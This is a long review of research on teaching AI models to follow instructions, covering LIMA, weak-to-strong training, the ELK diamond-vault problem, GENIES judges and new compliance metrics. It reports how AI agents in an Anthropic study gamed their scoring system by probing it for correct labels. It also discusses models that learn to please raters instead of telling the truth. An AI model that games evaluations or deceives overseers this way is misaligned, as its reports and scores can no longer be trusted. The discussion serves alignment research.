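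Each of these demonstrations could teach a bad habit if used alone. A model trained only on the landlord and tenant question might learn to ask a question before every task, and one trained only on the missing page might learn to do less and apologise for it. The set also needs clear requests that get an immediate answer, and finished tasks that the response reports as finished.

OpenAI had this kind of trouble with InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they told the people rating its responses to reward humility about what it knew. The model then hedged on easy questions. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instruction to the raters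 was partly to blame. The model also accepted false premises. Asked why people should eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. They attribute this to the training set having few requests with false premises.

The office worker's own mistakes are another risk. The worker would probably miss a pair of clauses that make the tenant responsible for the roof only when read together. A model trained on hundreds of such lists might learn to miss these pairs too, even if it could have found them.

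### Choosing what to demonstrate

The simplest way to avoid teaching mistakes is to demonstrate only tasks within the demonstrator's skill, such as a two-page lease, so that the demonstrator can tell whether the response is right. The quality of responses also seems to matter more than their number. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, trained a small model on 2,000 answers from a family of question-and-answer websites. Filtering the answers for quality and style raised the model's helpfulness by half a point on a six-point scale. Varied questions also worked better than the same number of how-to articles, though the two sources may have differed in other ways. However, easy tasks never show the model what to do when a task is beyond its skill.

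Giving the same input with different instructions, as in the two requests for lists, keeps the model from learning to ignore the instructions. If every lease in the training set came with the same request, the model could learn to produce the list without reading the request. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, found that models can do well with such shortcuts. They deleted everything from the training instructions except the permitted outputs, and the resulting models did about as well as models trained on the full instructions.

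A demonstrator can produce many variations with little effort by adding limits that a short program can check. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, combined ordinary requests with limits on features such as length, format and required words. They mostly used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for each limit it met, but the same checks can also select demonstrations. Training with up to five or six limits per request gave the best results, even though the tests never used more than three. This training can also make responses worse. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, models trained this way tend to obey the rule but write a poorer recipe. One model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

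Partial work with an honest report is the only option here that shows a model what to do when it can't finish a task. Demonstrators can produce this even for tasks beyond their skill, because they know which parts they did. But a person with little skill stops early, and the model might learn to stop at the same point even when it could continue. One remedy is for the demonstrator to let the model attempt the task first, then read the log and write an honest report of that attempt.

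LIMA offers some related evidence on how many such examples a model needs. Its training set included 13 responses that refused all or part of a harmful request. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive requests, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worse when that intent was implicit. If honest reporting works similarly, a few examples might teach a model to report honestly in obvious cases but not reliably in subtle ones.

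The remaining option is to have a model write the examples and let people choose which to keep. A model may write better lists than the office worker, and it can write thousands of them, but most may need discarding. When Pyatkin and colleagues gave five models requests with up to five limits, between 6% and 26% of the responses met every limit. A program filtered those responses. The office worker could also filter out lease responses that lack quotations or give unwanted advice, but couldn't check whether the lists are complete, so the examples kept could still teach the model to write lists that only look complete. Having more examples doesn't make up for this. People generally preferred LIMA's responses to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 automatically generated examples.

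A sensible set of demonstrations would probably mix these kinds. Most would show easy tasks done under many different instructions, and partial work would cover tasks beyond the demonstrators' skill.

### How few examples it takes

Nobody could write a demonstration for every task, so the method depends on models following instructions that the examples didn't cover. InstructGPT was an encouraging early example. Its developers started with GPT-3, a model trained to predict text, and trained it on demonstrations for about 13,000 requests, then on ratings. More than 96% of the data was in English, but the model wrote a story in French when asked to in French. It also answered questions about code, though the raters had done little to teach it this, since they were generally told to skip responses that needed expertise they lacked.

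Ouyang and colleagues illustrated this spread with requests chosen to show it, but didn't measure it. They reported that the model often replied in English to requests in other languages, and its sample answer about code was not quite right. GPT-3 could already do both kinds of task with careful prompting, so the training seems to have extended compliance to skills the model already had.

A year later, Zhou and colleagues got similar behaviour from far fewer examples. They trained LIMA, a model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 demonstrations, without ratings. They checked 50 responses by hand, and 44 met the requirements of the request. They also checked 20 responses to requests unlike any in the training set, and 16 did. Twenty is a small sample, and the people who wrote the test requests had been in contact with those who wrote the training requests.

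To explain the result, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities while learning to predict text, and that later training teaches it which style of response to use with people. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed even the requests, training a model only on LIMA's responses. An AI judge compared its output with that of a model trained on both. Winning 50% of the comparisons would have meant equal quality; the model trained without requests won 43.3%, and the same model without any of this training won 2.4%. Training on a single kind of task also worked to some extent, though training on chess games did not. A model trained only to write poems from their titles won about 23% and still wrote recipes and biographies when asked.

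Even without training, the original model reached a win rate of 24.4% when combined with three handwritten rules that gradually make the response more likely to end, discourage repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 words. This seems to work because the original model could already match responses to requests. It gave the right response a higher probability than a response to some other request 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than after training.

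These results are encouraging for a demonstrator who can't cover every task. But if a model learns to follow requests from examples that contain no requests, the examples didn't teach it what a request means. They may bring out a habit the model picked up from human writing, in which case the demonstrator has less control over that habit than the small number of examples suggests. Also, the comparisons judged general quality, so they are weak evidence that the models keep to strict limits.

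### What later work confirms and limits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis precise enough to measure. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program P that uses the model and scores at least δ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

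The program's length includes any examples or extra weights it carries. If the hypothesis is right, a short program should be enough to get good performance from a model that has learned only to predict text. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought it to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics problems, while none of the models had scored above 29.6% unaided. Following instructions with checkable limits took more information. The models reached their best scores with programs of slightly over 1.25 megabytes, still far smaller than the terabytes of text they had learned from. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so shorter ones than these may exist.

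General demonstrations don't bring out every skill equally well. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that, for mathematics and for questions that take several steps, 1,000 examples of the task itself worked far better than LIMA's 1,000 general examples. A demonstrator who can't do the task can't write examples of it.

Compliance with limits also generalizes less than the early results suggested. In mid-2025, leading models did well on a popular test with 25 kinds of limit, and even small models scored above 80%. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new kinds, and models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on them. They concluded that most models had learned the familiar limits too narrowly. That probably explains part of the drop, but a lack of skill could also contribute, because some of the new limits are hard to meet, such as keeping a ratio of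 two statements to every question. Training on a greater variety of limits raised one small model's score on the new test from 28.9 to 45.9. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) reports gains on the same test from training models to reason about instructions before responding.

Examples in the request itself, which don't change the model, are even less dependable. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025), models struggled with simple instructions about multiple-choice questions when the style of the option labels changed. Adding three worked examples helped 15 of 20 models, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant. All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

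### Two lessons from the same examples

People can judge the work in all these tests, so the tests don't address the main objection to demonstrations. Suppose the office worker writes 10,000 perfect examples within their skill. Every response does what the user asked, and a human rater would approve every one. A model could learn from them to do what the user asked or to do what a rater would approve, and the examples fit both equally well. The two lead to different behaviour only where raters can't tell good work from bad. There, a model that had learned to seek approval might give the tenant a confident, tidy list instead of a fuller one with an acknowledged gap.

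In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a version of this problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating a complicated vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. People can't follow the actions, so they judge them by the predicted video. But the video could show a diamond either because the diamond is safe or because someone has tampered with the camera. In the second case, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, so in some sense it knows the camera was tampered with.

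Developers could add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce:

- The direct translator takes the predictor's own account of what happened and puts it into human terms.
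- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video, and gives that answer.

In the training situations people are always right, so both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If someone later steals the diamond and tampers with the camera in a way people can't detect, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

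Mistakes in the training data favor a reporter that predicts what people believe over one that tells the truth. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 situations, a reporter that always tells the truth is penalized on those 100, while one that perfectly predicts people's beliefs is never penalized. Demonstrators who take on tasks slightly beyond their skill create the same problem, which is a good reason to leave out examples they are unsure of.

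### Trying to separate the lessons

One reply is to find examples where the demonstrator knows something a rater would miss. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Similarly, the office worker could write two harmless-looking clauses that together cost the tenant money, and bury them in a long lease. The demonstrated response reports the pair. A rater who didn't know about the pair would have approved a list that left it out, so this example favours doing what the user asked over merely getting approval.

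This is a practical improvement, but Christiano and colleagues explain why it is incomplete. The model could learn to give the answer an extremely careful person would reach after considering every trick a person might think of. It would then get all the planted cases right but still fail when a fault depends on something no person understands. AI assistants could teach people more, which would let them plant a wider range of faults. But ordinary training may give a model knowledge faster than people can acquire it, even with that help.

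Another reply is to make training favour the direct translator even when both reporters give the same answers. Penalising complexity should do this, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But the dictionary may grow as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so beyond some point the penalty would favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computation, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they found a possible counterexample to that too, in which imitating human reasoning takes little computation.

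Developers could also check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across nearly identical situations. If it mentions tampering where the tampering is obvious but not where it is hidden, it may be simulating a person. But a reporter could learn to look consistent. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A reporter that simulates a person could get that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among stories a person would find believable.

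These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not that it probably would. ARC rejects a method if it fails in any plausible case, because it wants one that keeps working however capable AI becomes. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that training on easy questions would produce honest answers to hard ones, since translating its own understanding may be the most natural way for a model to answer. They also describe a more limited hope, that people could use aids such as debate to train only weaker systems, which would then help find a better method.

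Experiments can test whether the simple approach works, but the usual ones may make it look safer than it is. In weak-to-strong training, the larger model could learn to copy the smaller one's mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that a large model may know little about how small models go wrong, whereas future systems will probably know a lot about how people think and behave. A model that fails to imitate a small model's mistakes might still be very good at working out what a human rater wants to see.

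## Whether compliance learned on easy tasks carries over to hard ones

An office worker who writes demonstrations with short leases hopes the model will also do what users ask with leases where the worker couldn't judge the result. Burns and colleagues had the same hope for complicated code, because supervisors would only need to draw out the model's existing knowledge of whether its code follows the instructions.

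Researchers have run many experiments on what carries over from weak supervision or easy examples, but most of these experiments measure whether the model's answers are correct. A model can learn to answer harder questions correctly without becoming more likely to follow instructions.

### A weak supervisor and a strong student

Burns and colleagues used a small language model as a stand-in for human supervisors. For each kind of task, they took three steps:

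1. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the larger model can do.

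They then calculated how much of the distance between the supervisor and the ceiling the student had covered. They call this the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 85%. The student has gained 10 points out of a possible 25, so its PGR is 0.4. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. Even a student with a perfect PGR would be wrong 15% of the time in this example, and PGR doesn't show how many of its errors are false acceptances. Calculating it also requires correct labels, which nobody has for work beyond human skill.

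The student nearly always beat its supervisor. On 22 sets of language tasks, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor. Burns and colleagues then added a confidence loss, a term in the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers even when they differ from the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

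In chess, the student recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. It did better when Burns and colleagues used models of intermediate size, each learning from the one below.

The results were worst for reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot responses people prefer. This is the task closest to judging compliance, since people's preferences depend partly on whether a response does what they asked. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, which in the example above would raise its accuracy from 60% to 62.5%. Training the student first to predict the text of the conversations, without the preferences, increased the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues reached 30–40% by also stopping the training at the best moment, but they needed the correct labels to find that moment.

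The student also copied some of its supervisor's mistakes. Its rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 75% of the time, at least 15% of the student's answers must repeat the supervisor's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, and the confidence loss reduced the copying further.

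Encouraging a student model to trust its own answers makes sense when its supervisor is wrong about a fact, but it is riskier when the question is what the supervisor wants, because the supervisor is the authority on that. If a shop owner says that two people with the same surname and address are separate customers, a model that confidently calls them duplicates should defer to the owner.

### Differences from human supervision

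Burns and colleagues name two ways their experiment may be easier than having humans supervise models more capable than they are. One is that future models may find it easier to imitate their supervisors' mistakes.

The other difference is that the models in those experiments had probably already been trained on text about the tasks. Internet text contains science questions with answers, for example, so training on weak labels may only have drawn out what the student model had already learned from people's writing. Nobody has written down how to do work beyond human skill. A model might learn to do such work in another way, such as by trial and error, and that knowledge might be harder to draw out.

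As a partial check, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports an experiment in which an old image classifier supervised newer image models that had learned from pictures without labels. The newer models also beat their supervisor by a wide margin, which suggests that weak labels can draw out some knowledge that a model has never seen anyone express, at least in image recognition.

### From easy questions to hard ones

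A weak supervisor makes mistakes throughout its labels, whereas people can often label easy tasks reliably but can't label hard ones at all. Other researchers therefore train a model on easy questions with correct answers and test it on hard ones, which is closer to the office worker's situation.

Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that training on easy tasks alone could work better than training on both easy and hard ones. The models they trained to judge answers generalized to harder tasks, but models trained to produce answers from easy examples did not necessarily generalize.

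Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, whose summary of Sun's work this is, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They took six sets of questions, mostly on science, mathematics and reasoning, and estimated how hard each question is for language models from the recorded answers of thousands of models. Their formula comes from educational testing. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the chance of a correct answer is

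P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is two units higher, it has an 88% chance.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less on more distant ones. On levels far from the one used for training, it sometimes made a model worse.

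These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers define "hard" differently. Sun and colleagues used human judgements of difficulty, Hase and colleagues used both human and model-based measures, and Kordi and colleagues used only the models' results. Human and model-based measures of difficulty were only weakly related. In one set of mathematics problems, for instance, those that took more steps to solve were no harder for the models. A model may therefore appear to generalise from easy to hard questions when the "hard" ones were not much harder for it.

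The studies also made different comparisons. Hase and colleagues asked whether easy examples work as well as hard ones, which can be true even when neither kind improves the model much. Kordi and colleagues also checked whether training improved on the original model. Their ten difficulty levels can also show a gradual decline that a division into easy and hard would hide. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning, while Kordi and colleagues trained models on worked answers.

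For someone supervising work beyond their own skill, what matters is how hard a task is for humans. A task that no office worker can do may be easy for the model, and then the decline that Kordi and colleagues found may not apply. But all of these studies measure whether answers are correct, so they offer some evidence about whether a model trained on short leases will find the expensive clauses in long ones, and almost none about whether it will leave out advice when the user doesn't want any.

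Tasks can also differ in form. Developers like to train models on code because a computer can check the results, but most users write requests in ordinary language. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) gave models the same planning problems as code, as graphs and in plain English. Training on code or graphs alone did not reliably help with the English versions. Training on graphs and then on English did help, raising a small model's accuracy to 78%, compared with 70% after the same amount of training on English alone. This study also measured correct answers rather than compliance, but it gives a reason not to assume that what a model learns in one form will carry over to another.

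### Researchers made of software

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a large improvement in weak-to-strong training, found mostly by AI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of raising PGR. The copies proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor and student were both small models, and their main task was to pick the better of two chat responses.

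Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they may have fitted their methods to that test.

Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, with only its settings changed, scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse.

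Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and a set of preferences about helpfulness. It gained 0.5 points, which is within noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method in its summary, but according to the full report it had scored 0.78 on the original task. Nobody has therefore reported how the method that scored 0.97 does at that scale.

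The researchers' method estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong, partly from which response the strong model prefers, and then trains the student on the corrected labels. In the larger trial, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect that they elicited these preferences poorly, since they only had the model choose between the letters A and B. Either way, the method depends on the strong model already having a usable preference between the responses.

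These experiments come closer to testing compliance than the science questions do, but a preference between two chat responses can depend on accuracy and friendliness as well as how well each follows the request. A student could recover most of the gap by learning about accuracy and tone, and still be poor at noticing that a response broke a limit. The mathematics and code tests measure whether the student can recognise correct work.

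The agents did not always do what the researchers wanted. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. On the code task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents extracted the correct labels from the scoring system by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, but Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified them. The researchers could understand the agents' methods in far less time than it would have taken to invent them, but they expect understanding such methods to become harder.

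### Judges that learned something else

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether a model can learn what compliance is. They trained models to judge which of two responses better follows an instruction, then tested them on different kinds of instruction. In some tests, the training instructions were easy and the test instructions were hard, with difficulty defined by how many English speakers could evaluate the task.

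At first, the judges seemed to have learned to recognise compliance in general. One trained on easy visual puzzles scored 75% on much harder ones, where guessing would score 50%. Another, trained only on Python programming, judged 84% of American history questions correctly.

Clymer and colleagues then wrote tests in which following the instruction means giving a worse answer. In one, the instruction asks for a wrong answer to a science question, so a correct answer doesn't comply. The judge trained on programming chose the compliant response only 42% of the time. The same model could reach 95% after training on examples of this kind, so it could tell the responses apart.

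Another test added a reward for disobeying. In a simplified version, the responder is told to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capitals, even though it would receive $100 for using capitals. A judge trained on mathematics preferred the disobedient response slightly more than half the time.

When users want accurate, helpful answers, a judge that simply prefers such answers looks like a judge of compliance. Clymer and colleagues compared trained judges with a simple rule that picks whichever response the untrained model assigns a higher probability. Training on easy general instructions helped with hard ones, but training on easy programming tasks left a judge slightly worse than the rule on hard programming tasks. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes as the rule.

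This experiment showed the problem of two lessons fitting the same examples, and making the models larger did not solve it. Between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters, judges got better at unfamiliar subjects but not at the tests designed to expose what they had learned. Methods that use the model's internal workings did better on average, but even the best was close to guessing, or worse, on six of the 15 hardest tests.

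A more hopeful result was that, for most of the changes tested, adding six examples from the new kind of test to a training set of 650 completely changed what the judge learned. Anyone can write a request for a wrong answer to an easy question, so demonstrators could include such examples without extra skill. But a judge that had learned to prefer short responses kept doing so even when a tenth of its examples came from a set where the longer response was better.

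These models are old, and Clymer and colleagues studied judges, which may behave differently from models that write responses. But the distinction persists. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) notes that studies of instruction training mainly test whether models can do new tasks, and rarely test whether they will set aside a familiar goal when told to. It also cites work from 2025 in which trained models failed to follow simple instructions to change their answers to multiple-choice questions.

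### Training on easy requests and testing on harder ones

Image generation provides a cleaner test, because a program can check requirements such as "three red circles to the left of two blue squares". In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained an image model on such requests, rewarding it for each requirement it met. They then tested it on requests more complex than any in its training. An image counted as correct only if it met every requirement.

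The table shows how often it did so without training, after training on simple requests, and after training on requests as varied in complexity as those in the test. The last column applies the PGR formula to these figures, using the untrained model's rate in place of the supervisor's.

| Complexity of the test requests | Untrained | Trained on simple requests | Trained on the full range | Share of the gap recovered |
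|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–26 | 0.4% | 17.5% | 45.6% | 0.38 |
| 26–31 | 0.1% | 8.4% | 38.4% | 0.22 |
| 31–48 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 21.8% | 0.06 |

Training on simple requests carried over to more complex ones, but the benefit shrank quickly as complexity increased. The model had learned to meet individual requirements better than to meet them all at once. On the harder requests, training on simple ones closed 79% of the gap in how closely the images matched each requested number of objects, but only 55% of the gap in how often they got every number right.

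Some of this decline occurs because a longer list of requirements gives a model more chances to fail. If a model meets each requirement 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will meet all of them in 77% of requests with five requirements and 36% of requests with 20.

People preferred the trained model's images in about 72% of comparisons on ordinary prompts unrelated to the exercise. But the training also changed the model's style, and in one case it drew a vase as a flat shape without shading.

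The harder requests in these experiments only have more requirements, and anyone can still count the circles to check the result. Some of the improvement may also come from the model drawing better rather than complying better. Still, Li and colleagues trained a model to meet the requirements of easy requests and measured how well it met those of harder ones, which the studies of science questions did not do.

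Experiments with language models have tested new settings rather than harder tasks. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes a small model trained on about 900 single requests, with requirements written by experts. Its score for remembering earlier instructions in longer conversations, which were not part of the training, rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) reports gains of 6 to 7 points on conversations and tasks for AI agents after training on different kinds of limit.

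The same training lowered the second model's scores on some general tests. *Instructions are all you need* attributes this to a difference between reasoning and following instructions, which it treats as distinct abilities, so training one can weaken the other. If that is right, compliance can improve while accuracy falls, or the reverse, and a study that measures only one can't be relied on for the other.

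### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains a model to comply on tasks that a group of people can judge, then measures its compliance on tasks that the same people can't. Clymer and colleagues came close, but they tested judges, and only on tasks where a model could succeed by imitating human judgement. Li and colleagues tested a model that produces work, but people could judge all of it.

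Researchers could run the experiment with leases. Office workers would write demonstrations using two-page leases they understand. Property lawyers would prepare long commercial leases and work out in advance what each test request requires. The researchers would first confirm that the office workers can't reliably judge responses about the long leases, to make sure the hard tasks are beyond their skill.

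They would then compare three copies of one model. The first gets no extra training, the second learns from the office workers' short leases, and the third, which sets the ceiling, learns from the lawyers' demonstrations with long leases. All three get the same test requests about leases they haven't seen, and lawyers mark the responses without knowing which copy wrote them.

The test requests should make it possible to tell compliance apart from a good answer:

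- A user wants only the costs that arise after moving out. A model that lists every expensive clause has done accurate work but has not complied.
- A schedule is missing from the lease, and the user has asked to be told about anything the model couldn't check. A complete-looking list with no mention of the schedule doesn't comply, even if everything on it is right.
- The user asks for the clauses in the order they appear, with no advice, although the lease contains a term that any lawyer would warn about. This shows whether the model keeps to a limit when a more helpful response would break it. The researchers should choose a term that does no serious harm if the user isn't warned, or the lawyers may reasonably disagree about what the request implies.

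For some requests, the quality of the response should also depend on faults that the lawyers can see and the office workers would miss. If the model's responses to those requests match what the office workers would have approved, it has probably learned to satisfy its supervisors.

The lawyers would score the limits and reports separately from the accuracy of the lists, because a single score could easily hide a difference between the two. Suppose the untrained copy keeps to the limits in 50% of responses, the copy trained on short leases in 80%, and the copy trained by lawyers in 90%. The gap recovered for compliance is 30/40, or 0.75. If the three copies find 40%, 44% and 80% of the expensive clauses, the gap recovered for accuracy is only 4/40, or 0.1. In that case the office workers would have taught the model little about leases, but they would have taught it to do as it was told, which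 was their only aim.

The researchers should repeat the test with leases of increasing difficulty, because both Kordi and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that training helps less as the gap in difficulty between the training and test tasks grows. A result from leases slightly too hard for an office worker is weak evidence about much harder ones. The experiment is limited to leases that lawyers can judge, so anyone applying it to work that no person can judge would have to extrapolate the trend without being able to check it.

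## Telling a failure to comply from a lack of skill

A tenant asks a model to list only the costs that arise after he moves out, and it lists every expensive clause in the lease. It may have ignored the limit, or it may be unable to work out when each cost arises. The list looks the same either way, but training the model to respect limits would fix only the first fault. Researchers can tell the two apart on tasks where they know the right answer and can find out whether the model is able to work it out too.

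### One question, two instructions

The simplest test gives a model the same question twice with different instructions. In the version described in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (July 2026), the first instruction is to give the usual answer, and the second is to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment (positive or negative), or double the answer to an arithmetic problem.

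Suppose a model is asked how many pencils there are in seven boxes of six, and then asked for double the answer. The correct responses are 42 and 84. If the model answers 42 both times, it can do the arithmetic but hasn't followed the second instruction. If it answers 40 and then 80, it has got the arithmetic wrong but followed the instruction. If it answers 40 and then 57, we can't tell much about whether it was trying to double anything.

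The instruction-following failure rate, or IFFR, therefore uses only the questions that the model gets right when asked in the usual way. If y is the correct answer to the original question, then

IFFR = P(second answer = y | first answer = y)

This rate is the number of questions on which the model gives the original answer both times, divided by the number it gets right the first time. A lower rate is better.

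Dividing by the number of problems a model can solve matters when models differ in skill. Suppose two models are told to double their answers, and each gives the original, undoubled answer on 240 of 1,000 problems. By that count, they ignore the instruction equally often. But one model can solve only 300 of the problems, and the other can solve 950. If those include all 240 on which each model ignored the instruction, the weaker model's rate is 240/300, or 80%, and the stronger one's is 240/950, or about 25%. The raw counts match only because the weaker model can't solve the other 700 problems and so can't give the original answers to them.

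The test covered five models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. The table gives their results on a set of school science questions, where the second instruction was to choose a wrong option, and on MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems, where the second instruction was to double the answer.

| Parameters | Science: correct when asked normally | Science: IFFR | MultiArith: correct when asked normally | MultiArith: IFFR |
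|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 65.0% | 79.8% | 8.7% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 80.3% | 92.1% | 5.9% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 91.7% | 36.1% | 48.3% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 94.5% | 20.1% | 78.3% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 97.5% | 0.5% | 97.0% | 17.7% |

The second-smallest model knew the answers to 80% of the science questions. When told to choose a wrong option, it still chose the right one on 92% of the questions it knew. Measuring only its accuracy would not have revealed this. The largest model almost always followed the instruction.

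MultiArith is an exception to the pattern. Between the 9-billion and 27-billion models, accuracy rose by almost 19 points, but the failure rate more than tripled. The largest model was the best at the arithmetic, yet it sometimes went back to the familiar task of giving the answer. I would not conclude much from this one rise, because the set is small and the failure rate on another set of arithmetic problems fell from 6.3% to 1.4% between the same two models.

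The result also depended on wording. The researchers phrased each instruction in three ways. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rates varied so widely between phrasings that it must have followed one almost every time and failed to follow another most of the time. When a model doesn't follow an instruction, it is therefore worth rewording it before deciding that the model won't comply.

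The rate separates skill from compliance less cleanly in arithmetic than in multiple choice. It counts only a return to the original answer, so it misses a model that tries to double 42 and writes 82. The models also had to give the answer alone, without any working, and some may have had the skill to solve a problem in one step but not to solve and double it in one step. Choosing a wrong option doesn't require that skill, since a model that knew nothing could comply three times out of four by picking among the four options at random.

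All five models are small by current standards, and the rate shows that a model failed to follow an instruction without showing why.

### Credit for the right kind of answer

The failure rate leaves out every question the model can't answer, and those questions matter most for work at the edge of its skill. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder et al., 2026) covers them with a measure called instructional accuracy, which gives credit for an answer of the right type even if the answer is wrong.

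One of the paper's instructions asks for an animal's most typical colour. A second AI model judges whether the response is the name of a colour. A model that calls a flamingo green still gets credit for following the instruction, even though its answer is wrong. Most of the models tested, which had 1 billion or 7 billion parameters, scored above 50% on most tasks.

People can apply this measure without the skill that the task requires, since someone who has never seen a flamingo can recognise the name of a colour. But the measure is so lenient that a model could get full marks by answering "brown" for every animal. When the instruction asked for the opposite of an adjective, the judge checked only that the response was an ordinary English adjective, so "warm" or even "hot" would pass as the opposite of "hot". The measure can catch a model that does a different kind of task, but not one that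 gives the right kind of word without trying to answer the question.

### Robots that finish the job their own way

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores success and obedience separately for models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. It distinguishes instructions about what to do, such as putting a carrot on a plate, from instructions about how to do it, such as holding the carrot by its green end. A robot can break the second kind and still finish the job.

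The benchmark has three simulated tasks. In one, the robot is asked to grasp a particular end of a carrot, and in another, to put a spoon on a particular half of a towel. The instruction names each option in half of the trials, so a robot that ignores the instruction should still do what was asked about half the time by chance.

Publicly available models completed the carrot task in 55% of trials, and grasped the correct end in 54.5% of those successes. They completed the towel task in 50.8% of trials, and used the correct half in 52.5% of those successes. Someone who checked only whether the models completed the tasks would miss that the instruction made almost no difference.

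In the third task, a barrier that the camera can't see blocks one side of the carrot, and the instruction states which side is open. The robots succeeded 52 times across the public models and the ones Park and colleagues retrained, and in all 52 the arm passed over the barrier.

A score of zero is lower than the robots should get by ignoring the instruction, so it may not be disobedience. Their usual route probably crosses the barrier whichever side is open, and they may be unable to make the detour. The chance-level scores on the other tasks are also ambiguous, because a robot would score 50% whether it picked an end at random or could only grasp the green end. To rule out a lack of skill, someone has to see the robot grasp each end.

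Another experiment by Park and colleagues comes closer to this. They took failed trials and gave the robot opposite corrections from the same starting point, such as moving left in one run and right in the other. They checked whether the arm's path differed in the direction the corrections called for. With the original models, it did about 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. After they retrained the models on the same recorded movements with a written description of each stage, the figure rose to about 84%.

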